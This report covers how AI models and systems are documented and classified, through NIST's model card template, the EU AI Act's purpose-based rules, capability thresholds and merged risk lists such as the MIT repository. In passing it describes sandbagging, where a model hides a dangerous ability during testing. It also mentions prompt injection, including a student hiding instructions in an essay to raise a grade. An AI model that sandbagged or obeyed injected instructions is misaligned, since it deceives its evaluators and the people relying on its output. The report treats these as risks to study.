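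Earlier, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) had recommended that developers provide every field, but did not require it. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that the basic template has to suit every kind of organisation and model, and they leave stricter rules to profiles.

Anyone can write a profile for a particular industry, type of model, level of risk or region. A profile can add fields, divide them into subfields, and make optional fields recommended or required, but it cannot relax the basic template. For example, NIST says a profile for medical datasets would probably require a privacy policy, while one for pictures of stars would not. A group of universities could write a profile for exam monitors that requires error rates by skin tone.

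The default profile is less demanding. It puts results for separate groups, the main point of the 2018 model card, in an optional subfield. It recommends a risk analysis if public reports have already traced harm to the model or to similar ones, while the default profile for datasets requires the equivalent analysis. A vendor that claims conformity must state whether it means the basic template or a particular profile, and buyers would benefit from checking which.

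The template may still change a good deal. NIST set 16 September 2026 as the deadline for comments on the draft. It plans to send a final version to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. INCITS/AI would then have to propose it as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it, before the usual drafting and voting could begin. NIST doesn't expect to maintain the document after that, and would have no special control over which fields the eventual standard requires.

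### How much to write down

Longer forms aren't always better. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that detail about training data can help a buyer judge a model but may also expose private information, trade secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could use. Long documents are also harder for the public to understand, cost more to produce and are harder to keep current. A company can revise a two-page card far faster than a 120-page one, and a thorough account of last year's version may mislead someone using this year's. Recording decisions throughout development produces better documents than writing everything at the end, but it takes more staff time.

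NIST suggests a clear structure that lets readers skip what they don't need, or separate versions for different audiences, though every extra version is another document to update. It lets each organisation choose the balance that suits its objectives. This is practical, but two companies can follow the guidance faithfully and publish very different amounts.

### Whole systems

NIST's draft covers models in the narrow sense of an architecture and its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It doesn't cover the filters that check a chatbot's answers. Nor does it cover the exam monitor's webcam software, the rule that decides when an alarm appears, or the screen where the instructor sees it. A vendor could document its face-detection model in full without mentioning how the product turns a missing face into a high-priority warning.

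The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, objected to this limit when it appeared in the 2025 outline. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, not from datasets or models alone. CDT had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, and it asked NIST to acknowledge that such documentation is important and make it a focus of future work.

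NIST says it left systems out because practice at this level is less mature. In the outline, it notes that a system document would also have to cover matters such as interactions between models and the different goals that systems serve, and it calls system documentation a natural extension once the state of the art allows. In the July draft, Amironesei and Dunietz add that they found no principled way to include some components, such as safety filters, without including all of them. They leave whole systems to future work but give no timetable.

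CDT has the stronger argument about where the danger lies, as the exam monitor shows. NIST's caution is easier to defend if the template is meant for checking conformity, because that requires agreement on the fields. System cards support both sides, since companies can evidently write at this level but have not settled on common headings. CDT is asking for guidance, which is less than a full template, and NIST could provide it without waiting for agreement on the fields.

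CDT also asked for documents to distinguish the data used for initial training, later fine-tuning and testing, and the July draft's default profile does have subfields for the stage at which a developer used each dataset. Developers may also add their own main fields. The exam vendor could use one to explain its alarm rule, but a competitor could omit the rule or describe it completely differently.

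## Classifying systems by what they are for or by what they can do

The vendor of an exam monitor can fill in the "intended use" field of a form in one sentence, but the developer of a general chatbot can't, because customers may ask it for a poem, a tax calculation or a mark for an essay. People who design labels for AI systems disagree about how to handle such products. Some want to label every system by its purpose, arguing that harm depends on use. Others want to label systems by their capabilities, since a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose.

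### Harm depends on use

Face detection helps a phone camera to focus, and a mistake results in a blurred picture. In an exam monitor, the same mistake can make the exam unfair to a student. An inspector who knew only that both products detect faces couldn't tell which to examine first. Knowing the purpose also helps the inspector work out who could be harmed and which tests are relevant. A lawyer with no technical training can check a stated purpose against a sales brochure.

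The EU's AI Act bases most of its rules for AI systems on their intended purpose. Its definition of the term covers the context and conditions of the declared use. It also takes in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation, so one line in a contract doesn't settle what that use is. The European Commission's draft guidelines contrast intended purpose with "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is by definition a use outside that purpose.

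Annex III of the Act names eight areas in which AI can do serious damage to people's safety or rights:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A product in one of these areas is high-risk only if it is intended for one of the specific uses that the annex lists there. Education has four, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests. The Act's preamble explains that these uses are listed because such systems can determine the course of a person's education and working life.

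Providers must classify their own products before putting them on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. National market surveillance authorities supervise this process. Even if a product falls under a listed use, its provider can claim an exemption for certain minor tasks, provided the system doesn't profile people. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that averages grades teachers have already awarded. A provider can't obtain the exemption by splitting a grading product into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would treat modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

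The list of uses is exhaustive, which gives companies certainty but initially leaves out dangerous new uses. The Commission has to review the list every year and, under certain conditions, can add uses without a new act of Parliament.

### The EU database and the new dates

Providers of most Annex III systems must enter them in an EU database and describe their intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 71* page, most of the information will be open to the public. A parent could look up a product that a school has bought and see what its vendor says it is for.

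Providers that claim an exemption must register too. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, shortened their entries by removing the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the product is on sale. The provider must still write a full assessment, which authorities can request. The parent would see which exemption the vendor had claimed, but not why.

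The amendment also postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

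Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027, but that the amendment had not changed the separate article on registration. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* likewise lists the duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. Companies may therefore already be formally required to register in a database that doesn't exist yet. They could reasonably argue that the duty doesn't bind them yet, because the rules that make a system "high-risk" don't apply until December 2027. Until the database is set up, the public has no EU register of AI systems' purposes to consult.

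### Describing use in more detail

"High-risk" is a legal class, and a reader who wants to know how people use a system needs more than that. The OECD published a classification framework for this in 2022. As Golpayegani and colleagues describe it, the framework is a tool for assessing the possible risks and benefits of a use of AI along five dimensions:

- **People and planet:** who uses the system, whom it affects, and whether those people can opt out.
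- **Economic context:** the sector, the business function and how widely the organisation uses the system.
- **Data and input:** where the data come from, who has rights in them and whether they concern identifiable people.
- **AI model:** what type of model it is and how the developer built it.
- **Task and output:** what the system does, such as forecasting or recognising objects, and how far it acts without a person.

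The framework emphasizes use but also covers the technology. Two products with the same model could have identical entries under the fourth dimension and differ under the other four. Applying the framework takes more work than matching a system to a category in Annex III, and it doesn't produce a single class, so the user has to decide which answers matter.

NIST took a narrower approach in *AI Use Taxonomy* (NIST AI 200-1), which divides the use of AI into 16 "human-AI activities" (Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024). Each activity describes how a system contributes to a person's goal, whatever the technology or industry. For example, prediction means forecasting how likely a future outcome is, recommendation means proposing a manageable set of options, and decision making means choosing between them. Detection means finding out whether something is present, and monitoring means observing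 it over time.

The other activities are content creation, content synthesis, digital assistance, discovery, image analysis, information retrieval, performance improvement, personalisation, process automation, robotic automation and vehicular automation. A task can combine several activities. Suggesting a restaurant through a voice assistant, for example, combines digital assistance, personalisation and recommendation.

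Theofanos and colleagues hope that people in different fields can learn from one another by comparing activities. For example, someone who has worked out how to test wildfire monitoring might be able to help the makers of exam monitors. They based the list on common uses in industry, then checked it against NIST's own AI projects and lists of projects across the federal government. They published no figures from this check, and they call for more validation. Some of the activities overlap because "image analysis" describes what a system works on and "prediction" describes what it produces, so software that reads a scan to forecast a disease fits both. Theofanos and colleagues acknowledge that the two activities involving physical machines are at a different level of abstraction from the rest.

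The 16 activities are much coarser than the 118 purposes in Golpayegani and colleagues' taxonomy, but they distinguish software that advises a teacher from software that makes the decision, a difference that matters a good deal to the person affected.

### A general model has no fixed purpose

Supporters of capability labels think classifying by purpose works for an exam monitor but not for a model that can do thousands of things. Its developer can't list the uses in advance, because customers keep finding new ones. A statement of purpose would also leave out some of the worst possible uses. For example, a chatbot that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even though no company would advertise it for that.

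European lawmakers partly accepted this argument. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by risk, and Parliament and the member states' governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the result as regulating systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The strictest duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of calculation is easier to check than a model's capabilities, but it is only a rough guide to them.

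The OECD, which had published the framework based mainly on use, brought out a set of AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They rate AI on nine scales, each modelled on a human ability:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and critical thinking
- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- manipulation of objects
- robotic intelligence

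Each scale has five levels, from things computers have done well for years (level 1) to the full human ability (level 5). The levels in between describe increasingly difficult tasks in words that a minister or head teacher could follow. The first ratings, which described AI at the end of 2024, put no ability above level 3. Language was at level 3 and problem solving only at level 2. AI has improved quickly in the two years since, so those ratings are a poor guide to today's models, but the scales can still be used to describe them.

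The nine ratings show that AI can be strong in one area and weak in another, which a single score would hide. But the OECD rates the state of the art, not individual products, so a school that wanted to place a particular chatbot on the language scale would have to rate it itself.

An earlier proposal, "Levels of AGI", tried to fit the whole field into one grid. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the proposal in 2023, when researchers were arguing over whether chatbots already deserved the name. One side of the grid separated narrow systems from general ones. The other ranked performance against people:

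| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Ordinary software, such as a calculator |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues placed the ChatGPT of the time at level 1 of general AI. Among narrow systems, they placed the Go program AlphaGo at level 4 and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at level 5. The percentiles look exact, but the proposal included no set of tests for measuring them. It also included a second scale for autonomy, running from a tool under a person's full control to an agent that acts alone. They added this scale because the risk from a system depends partly on how people choose to deploy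 it, which is close to the argument for labelling systems by purpose.

### Capability thresholds

Companies that build the most capable models use a different sort of capability label, the capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. Companies set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, the policies that explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a threshold should work. The company chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and decides in advance how strong its protections must be once a model reaches it. If the company can't make them strong enough, it should stop development or deployment until it can.

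OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have a threshold for help with biological weapons, but they name and define it differently. The table paraphrases their frameworks from April 2025 (OpenAI), September 2025 (Google DeepMind) and February 2026 (Anthropic).

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
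| Name of threshold | "High" capability | "Critical capability level" for uplift, meaning added ability | Non-novel weapons production |
| Weapons covered | Biological and chemical | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical |
| Who gets the help | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People or groups with low to medium resources | People or groups with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
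| Result of the help | They can create known threats | Expected harm rises on a severe scale | They can make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |

Google DeepMind calls all its capability thresholds "critical", while OpenAI keeps the word for its upper level, which a model reaches if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production process without people. A report that a model had "reached a critical level" for biology would therefore mean very different things depending on the company. Anthropic also has an upper threshold, for help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

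The definitions also differ in substance. OpenAI compares the model's help with what a novice could do using the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays fixed as other products improve. Google DeepMind asks how much expected harm would rise in specified scenarios, which depends on the probability and size of an attack as well as on the model's knowledge. A model that could teach a novice to make a known poison might meet OpenAI's definition because the threat is known. If the poison would kill only a few people, the model might still fall short of the other two definitions because the damage would be too small.

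A threshold can still change what a company does when nobody is sure whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold then in force. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, also as a precaution. Neither company could have based its decision on the product's purpose, because both products were for general use.

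Outsiders have trouble checking these decisions. Stelling and colleagues scored the 2025 frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so a company and its critics can read the same test results and disagree about whether a model has crossed them. Most companies also did little to look for dangers they hadn't already named. The scores cover written commitments, and a company's actual practice may be better or worse. Vague thresholds matter more now that California requires large developers to publish such frameworks and can fine them for breaking their own.

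### A chatbot that grades essays

Suppose a secondary school gives its teachers a general chatbot, and they start using it to grade essays.

The chatbot may be high-risk when classified by purpose, depending on how the teacher uses its output. The Commission's draft separates *summative* evaluation, which counts towards a final result, from *formative* evaluation, which helps a student to improve. Grading an essay that counts towards the year's mark falls under "evaluating learning outcomes" in Annex III. Commenting on or scoring a practice essay doesn't, unless the teacher later uses the comments or scores to decide a grade. That would make the use high-risk even if the software hadn't changed.

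It also has to be settled who must meet the duties. If the chatbot's developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The developer would then be the provider of a high-risk system. If the developer has clearly excluded grading, the school may have changed the chatbot's purpose and become the provider instead. A school is badly equipped for that role because it would have to show that a model it didn't build and can't inspect meets the Act's requirements. Under the July amendment, a developer that has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one doesn't have to hand over the documentation the school would need.

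The OECD and NIST purpose labels add detail. Under the OECD's framework, the school would record that the students are the people affected, that they probably can't opt out, and that the data are their own writing. In NIST's terms, the chatbot is doing something close to recommendation if it proposes a grade for the teacher to accept or reject, and decision making if its grade stands. Writing comments is content creation. The AI Act puts both grading arrangements in the same class, along with exam monitors, so a student who wants to know whether a person read the essay would learn more from NIST's label.

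A reader can see from these labels who could be harmed and which duties apply, but not whether the chatbot is good at grading or that the model might help someone make a weapon. The weapon risk can matter even in a school, because a filter meant to block such help could stop the chatbot from marking a biology essay on how anthrax spreads.

If the same chatbot were classified by capability, it would have separate levels for language, critical thinking and knowledge on the OECD's scales. Its developer might also report that the underlying model had reached a threshold for biology or hacking. The school would learn that the model can probably follow a long argument, and that its developer has had to add protections. A low level for language would be a good reason not to use the chatbot for grading.

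A high level would not be enough to show that the chatbot is a suitable grader. The school also needs to know whether the chatbot gives the same essay the same grade twice, whether it marks down students writing in a second language, and whether a student can raise a grade by hiding an instruction to the chatbot in the text. A general language score doesn't measure any of these. The capability label would also be the same if a school used the chatbot to write lunch menus. A teacher choosing a grader needs results from a test on essays like the students' own, so the purpose determines which capability to measure. Theofanos and colleagues similarly suggest that each activity needs its own measures of performance.

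### Narrow purposes and misleading scores

Critics of purpose labels object that providers write the labels themselves. A company that wants to avoid the high-risk duties could call its product a "writing assistant", ban grading in its terms of service, and sell it to schools anyway. New York City's law on automated hiring tools leaves employers similar room to decide whether it covers them.

Defenders reply that the declared purpose is only part of the evidence. Under the Commission's draft, an exclusion in the terms of service has no effect if the company's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The limits have to be clear and consistent across all its materials. A sales page showing a teacher with a stack of graded essays would count against the "writing assistant". This approach works well against a company whose marketing contradicts its terms, but less well against one that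 keeps its materials consistent and knows from its usage data that teachers grade with the product anyway. Authorities would also need enough staff to review the materials.

The objection to capability labels is that a test score may not carry over to real use. A model that answers exam questions about viruses may be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, because much of the difficulty lies in handling equipment and noticing what has gone wrong. Tests can also underestimate a model, so a low score on a dangerous capability is less reassuring than it looks. Stelling and colleagues point out that people may find better ways to use a model after its release, for example by connecting it to new tools. They also raise the possibility that a model will hide a dangerous ability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging.

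Supporters of thresholds can accept much of this. For a catastrophic danger, they want an early warning rather than an exact forecast, and they would set the threshold low enough to leave a margin for error. An unnecessary filter is a minor inconvenience to users compared with the many deaths a missing one could cause. They can also repeat the tests after release, as tools improve. This reasoning is much less convincing for essay grading. A general language test would not reveal that a chatbot marks second-language writers too harshly, however large the safety margin, and a school could not reject every product that might have a fault, because that would rule out all of them.

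Purpose is therefore the better starting point where the harm depends on a particular setting and particular people, as in schools, hiring and lending, while capability is better where a single user anywhere could do enormous damage. Neither rule helps much when a general-purpose product causes serious harm through a use its provider never intended but could easily have foreseen.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU faced that problem with AI programs that produce fake intimate images of real people. Their July 2026 amendment bans such programs, along with those that produce child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026, and sets two alternative tests for providers. A provider breaks the ban if producing the images is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the ban if the system's capabilities, design or training make such images a foreseeable and repeatable result,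 and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Advertising a general image generator for another use, such as making birthday cards, doesn't exempt its maker. But the maker doesn't have to remove the system's ability to draw people if its safeguards reliably stop users from producing the banned images.

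## The case for one list of hazards

The EU's test for image generators depends partly on whether a result was foreseeable, and developers foresee more when they have a list of what can go wrong. Researchers, companies and governments have written dozens of these lists. Most use the word "risks" for their entries, although many entries give no estimate of how likely the harm is and so are what safety engineers call hazards.

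Supporters of a single merged list argue that separate lists have gaps their users can't see. Slattery and colleagues compared 74 lists and frameworks and identified 24 kinds of risk. The average list covered eight of them, with a range from one to 20. A company could work carefully through a typical list and still not consider two-thirds of the kinds of risk that other experts had described.

With all 24 hazards in one list, regulators can check which ones a company's safety plan leaves out, auditors can ask for evidence on each, and people who write tests can see which have no test yet. A merged list also helps with words that mean different things in different lists. "Privacy" can mean keeping a model from leaking personal details in its training data, or it can mean freedom from government surveillance, and a filter that stops the leaks does nothing about the surveillance.

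### Building the MIT repository

The comparison comes from the AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain. They define an AI risk loosely, as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI, so an entry doesn't need to include a probability.

On 4 April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for documents whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI, a word such as "taxonomy" and a word such as "hazard". They also followed citations in both directions and asked experts what the search had missed. This produced 17,288 documents.

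Two researchers screened the titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from each decision and moves the documents most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. They stopped after 50 irrelevant documents in a row, leaving 9,343 unscreened. Stopping early nearly made them miss an important paper, one of four they already knew to be relevant. It was several thousand places down the queue, and they found it only after switching to a different learning model, which ranked it in the top two. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. To qualify, a document had to be in English and cover AI risks in general, which ruled out lists for one industry or one kind of risk.

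Five researchers then copied the risks into a spreadsheet, with page numbers, and kept to the original descriptions. To sort the risks, the team tried to fit them into an existing taxonomy, changed the categories where some didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories worked. They had to develop categories this way twice, because no single set suited both the lists that explain how danger arises ("humans create dangerous AI by mistake") and those that name particular problems ("noisy training data").

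The team started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to classify causes. To classify the dangers themselves, it started from six areas of language-model risk that Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind had set out in 2022. Attacks on AI systems, races between developers and many system failures didn't fit well into those areas, so the team revised them and ended up with seven. One person sorted each entry, and about 87% could be placed. The rest were too vague or weren't risks by the team's definition, such as one that mentioned regulation without explaining what was dangerous about it.

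The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues released in August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 lists. Experts and members of the public have since suggested 122 more documents, of which 31 qualified. The repository's *Repository Update* (2025) records three rounds of additions, the latest in December 2025. The total in the March 2026 paper is 1,725 risks from 74 lists. This total includes repeats, because the researchers kept each list's entries separate and counted broad categories as well as the narrower ones inside them. A leak of personal data, for example, can appear many times.

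### Sorting one risk by cause and by domain

The taxonomy of causes records an *entity*, an *intent* and a *timing* for each entry. The entity is the human or AI whose decision leads to the risk. A risk counts as intentional if the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. Timing is relative to deployment, the point at which people other than the developers use the product. Each of the three has an "other" option for entries that are unclear or fit both answers.

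The second taxonomy sorts by domain. The percentages below come from the April 2025 version, in which Slattery and colleagues had 65 lists.

| Domain | Subdomains | Lists that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems | 68% |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality | 46% |
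| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | 71% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human autonomy | 49% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive races; failures of governance; environmental damage | 76% |
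| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; AI welfare; risks from several AIs interacting | 75% |

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a test made up of 1,000 computer-generated transcripts of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools such as web search. In one transcript, a user asks whether it is safe to combine lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, with potassium supplements. A medical tool warns the agent that the combination can raise blood potassium too high. The agent then reads posts from an online group whose members report no trouble, and tells the user that the combination is "viable with monitoring".

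This risk falls under the domain of false or misleading information, and its cause is an AI acting unintentionally after deployment. That combination of causal factors accounted for 15% of all entries in the April 2025 version, second only to people deliberately misusing a deployed system, at 18%.

Someone could reasonably object that the developers are to blame because they failed to train the agent to trust medical evidence over gossip. The entity would then be human and the timing before deployment. The MIT team avoids such arguments by classifying each risk as its source presents it. This keeps the team's own opinions out of the database, but the causal labels therefore reflect how authors write about AI rather than what investigations have found.

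### Lists made for other jobs

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known by its number, NIST AI 600-1, is a voluntary companion to the 2023 framework of the same name. It covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and defines 12 risks that such systems create or make worse:

- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
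- confabulation
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying too much on a system
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, such as parts from suppliers that nobody has vetted

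NIST included only risks for which there was evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That makes the list easier to defend to a sceptical manager, but less useful to someone looking for early warnings.

AILuminate, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, sends a chatbot thousands of prompts and counts the replies that break its rules. Like NIST's list, it has 12 categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, intellectual property, privacy, defamation, hate, sexual content and specialised advice. Several of them, such as weapons, privacy, intellectual property and hate, overlap with NIST's. A grader has to recognise each hazard in a written reply, which is a good reason to leave out environmental damage.

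AIR 2024, by Yi Zeng and colleagues, draws 314 detailed risk categories from eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China and 16 company policies. It groups them under four headings: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. A lawyer can use AIR 2024 to find a danger that one government regulates and another ignores, but it leaves out dangers that no policy mentions.

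IBM's AI Risk Atlas is for companies that build or buy AI. It groups risks mainly by where they arise, such as the training data, what users type or the output, so an engineer can find the ones that matter at a given stage.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has the shortest list, with four *systemic* risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign this part of the code must assess all four and look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights.

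The lists' different lengths are easy to justify, since a test needs categories that a grader can apply and a law needs a list that companies can work through. The MIT repository includes the lists from NIST, MLCommons and IBM, as well as AIR 2024. The EU code, published in July 2025, was not among the nine additions to the repository that December.

### False statements in six lists

A chatbot that states falsehoods with confidence is one of the best-known problems in AI, but the six lists deal with it very differently.

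| List | Where a false statement belongs |
|---|---|
| MIT repository | "False or misleading information" if inadvertent; under malicious use if it is part of a disinformation campaign |
| NIST AI 600-1 | "Confabulation"; "information integrity" covers the wider spread of unreliable content |
| AILuminate | No general category; some cases fall under defamation or specialised advice |
| AIR 2024 | "Mis/disinformation", under deception; advice in heavily regulated fields is separate |
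| IBM's atlas | "Hallucination"; "spreading disinformation" is a separate risk of misuse |
| EU code | Not one of the four named risks; a tendency to hallucinate is a possible *source* of systemic risk |

The answer about potassium belongs under NIST's "confabulation" because it is misleading. In AILuminate it would fall under specialised advice, where the usual problem is health, legal, financial or election advice given without a proper caution. A correct answer could therefore fail the test because it lacks a caution, and a confident mistake about the date of a battle would pass. A buyer would be wrong to take a good AILuminate grade as a sign that the chatbot is accurate.

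Some filters also have no category for false statements. One is Qwen3Guard, a model that checks other models' replies for unsafe content. Its instructions, which Li and colleagues reproduce, list eight categories, including violence, self-harm and copyright violation.

NIST chose "confabulation" for content that is false but confidently stated. Its definition also covers replies that depart from the user's prompt or contradict what the system produced earlier. "Hallucination" is the everyday term, but some commenters on NIST's work objected that it treats software as if it had a mind. NIST notes their objection and lists inappropriate anthropomorphising among the dangers under human-AI configuration, so using the term "hallucination" could contribute to another risk on the same list.

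Replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" only partly solves the problem, because doctors use "confabulation" for the false memories that some patients sincerely report. It is still the better fit, since a hallucination is a false perception and a chatbot's mistake is usually a plausible invention. But IBM and the EU code kept "hallucination", so anyone who compares the lists has to know that the two terms largely overlap. This is a good reason to merge the lists and put both terms under one heading.

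### Gaps, counts and politics

A merged list can't contain a danger that none of its sources mentions. Only two of the 74 documents discuss the welfare of AI systems, and only 7% discuss risks from several AIs interacting, although companies now run agents in large teams. The MIT repository had no separate subdomain for these interactions until 2025, which is relevant to whether fixed lists miss new behaviour.

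Slattery and colleagues reply that collecting the lists made these thin areas visible. They review suggestions twice a year and urge people writing new frameworks to cover neglected subjects instead of repeating popular ones. This is a fair answer for dangers that at least one author has described, but it doesn't help with dangers that nobody has described or that appear only in Chinese or in a specialist list for hospitals.

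The sources' loose definitions also carry over into the list. In the April 2025 version, only eight of the 65 documents explicitly defined risk, and those definitions differed. One resembled ISO's broad definition, and another defined risk as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. More than a third of the 74 documents in the current version don't define the type of AI they mean. Two entries with the same name may therefore refer to different types of AI and rely on different ideas of risk.

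Counting entries is a poor way to decide which hazards matter most. Toxic content accounted for 8% of entries in April 2025 and competitive races between developers for 1%, but this may be only because toxic content is easier to divide into sub-categories. The count also gives extra weight to people who publish often. Three of the 65 documents were closely related papers by Weidinger and colleagues, whose work had also supplied the starting categories.

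The maintainers acknowledge that the repository records neither likelihood nor severity, and that the right balance of attention depends on evidence they didn't collect. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us*, the project now also includes "expert-led prioritization" of the most pressing risks, and a separate catalogue sorts real incidents. Expert ratings are still opinions, but they are direct judgments of importance.

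No single institution can easily remove a subject from a merged list, an advantage that has become more relevant since 2025. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which now carries a notice that a revision is in progress. The instruction doesn't mention AI 600-1, but the entries there on information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts concern much the same subjects. If NIST dropped them, dozens of other lists in the MIT repository would still cover those subjects. The repository's weakness is that it depends on continued funding and staff. Its maintainers promise to label it a static archive if they stop updating it.

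### Separating source, behaviour and harm

Many lists mix causes, behaviour and consequences. NIST says it labels each risk by its "outcome, object, or source". A badly vetted supplier is a cause, confabulation is a behaviour, and environmental damage is a consequence. One chain of events can involve all three, so a company that counts its problems by category may count the same problem several times or choose its category arbitrarily.

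MIT's domains have this difficulty too. The potassium answer fits three subdomains, each in a different domain, because it is false information, it shows that the system is unreliable, and it does harm only if the user relies on it. The researchers acknowledge that the domains overlap, and their rule is to choose the single most relevant one. Their separate taxonomy of causes helps somewhat, but it records who was responsible and when, not what the system did.

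François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, argue that distinguishing risk, hazard and harm matters when deciding who is responsible. Researchers who study agents have since built this distinction into their categories. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, criticises flat lists that treat "prompt injection" and "unauthorised access" as equals. Prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI will read, is a method of attack, and unauthorised access is one possible result.

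The taxonomy in *AgentDoG*, which Li and colleagues also use, asks three questions about each failure:

- **Risk source:** where did the danger come from? There are eight answers, including a malicious user, a corrupted tool and a fault in the model itself.
- **Failure mode:** what did the agent do wrong? There are 14 answers, such as acting without permission or giving inaccurate information.
- **Real-world harm:** what damage resulted? There are ten answers, including financial loss and injury to health.

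These 32 labels allow 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 combinations, though many would make little sense. Li and colleagues label the source in the potassium case as unreliable information from the environment, the failure mode as inaccurate or misleading information from the agent, and the result as harm to health. If the agent had invented its answer without reading the online posts, only the source would change, to a fault in the model. *AgentDoG* likewise lists hallucination among the sources and the resulting false statement among the failure modes.

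The separation is useful because the remedies differ. An agent that believes online gossip needs better rules for weighing evidence, while one that invents answers needs a better model or a way to check facts. In another transcript, a corrupted tool issues a false fraud alert, so the agent denies a company funding. The failure mode is the same as in the potassium case, but the source is a tool and the harm is unfair treatment. A flat list with one entry for "misinformation" would group both cases and give an engineer little idea of what to repair.

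People can apply the labels fairly well. Three graduate students who study agent safety labelled 50 of the unsafe transcripts, and their choices matched the final labels 84.7% of the time for both source and harm. Agreement was lower for failure mode, at 67.3%, probably because some of the 14 answers are close in meaning. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, correctly judged 73.7% of all the transcripts safe or unsafe, but named the right failure mode in only 13.5% of the unsafe ones. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to test any software before using it to assign these labels.

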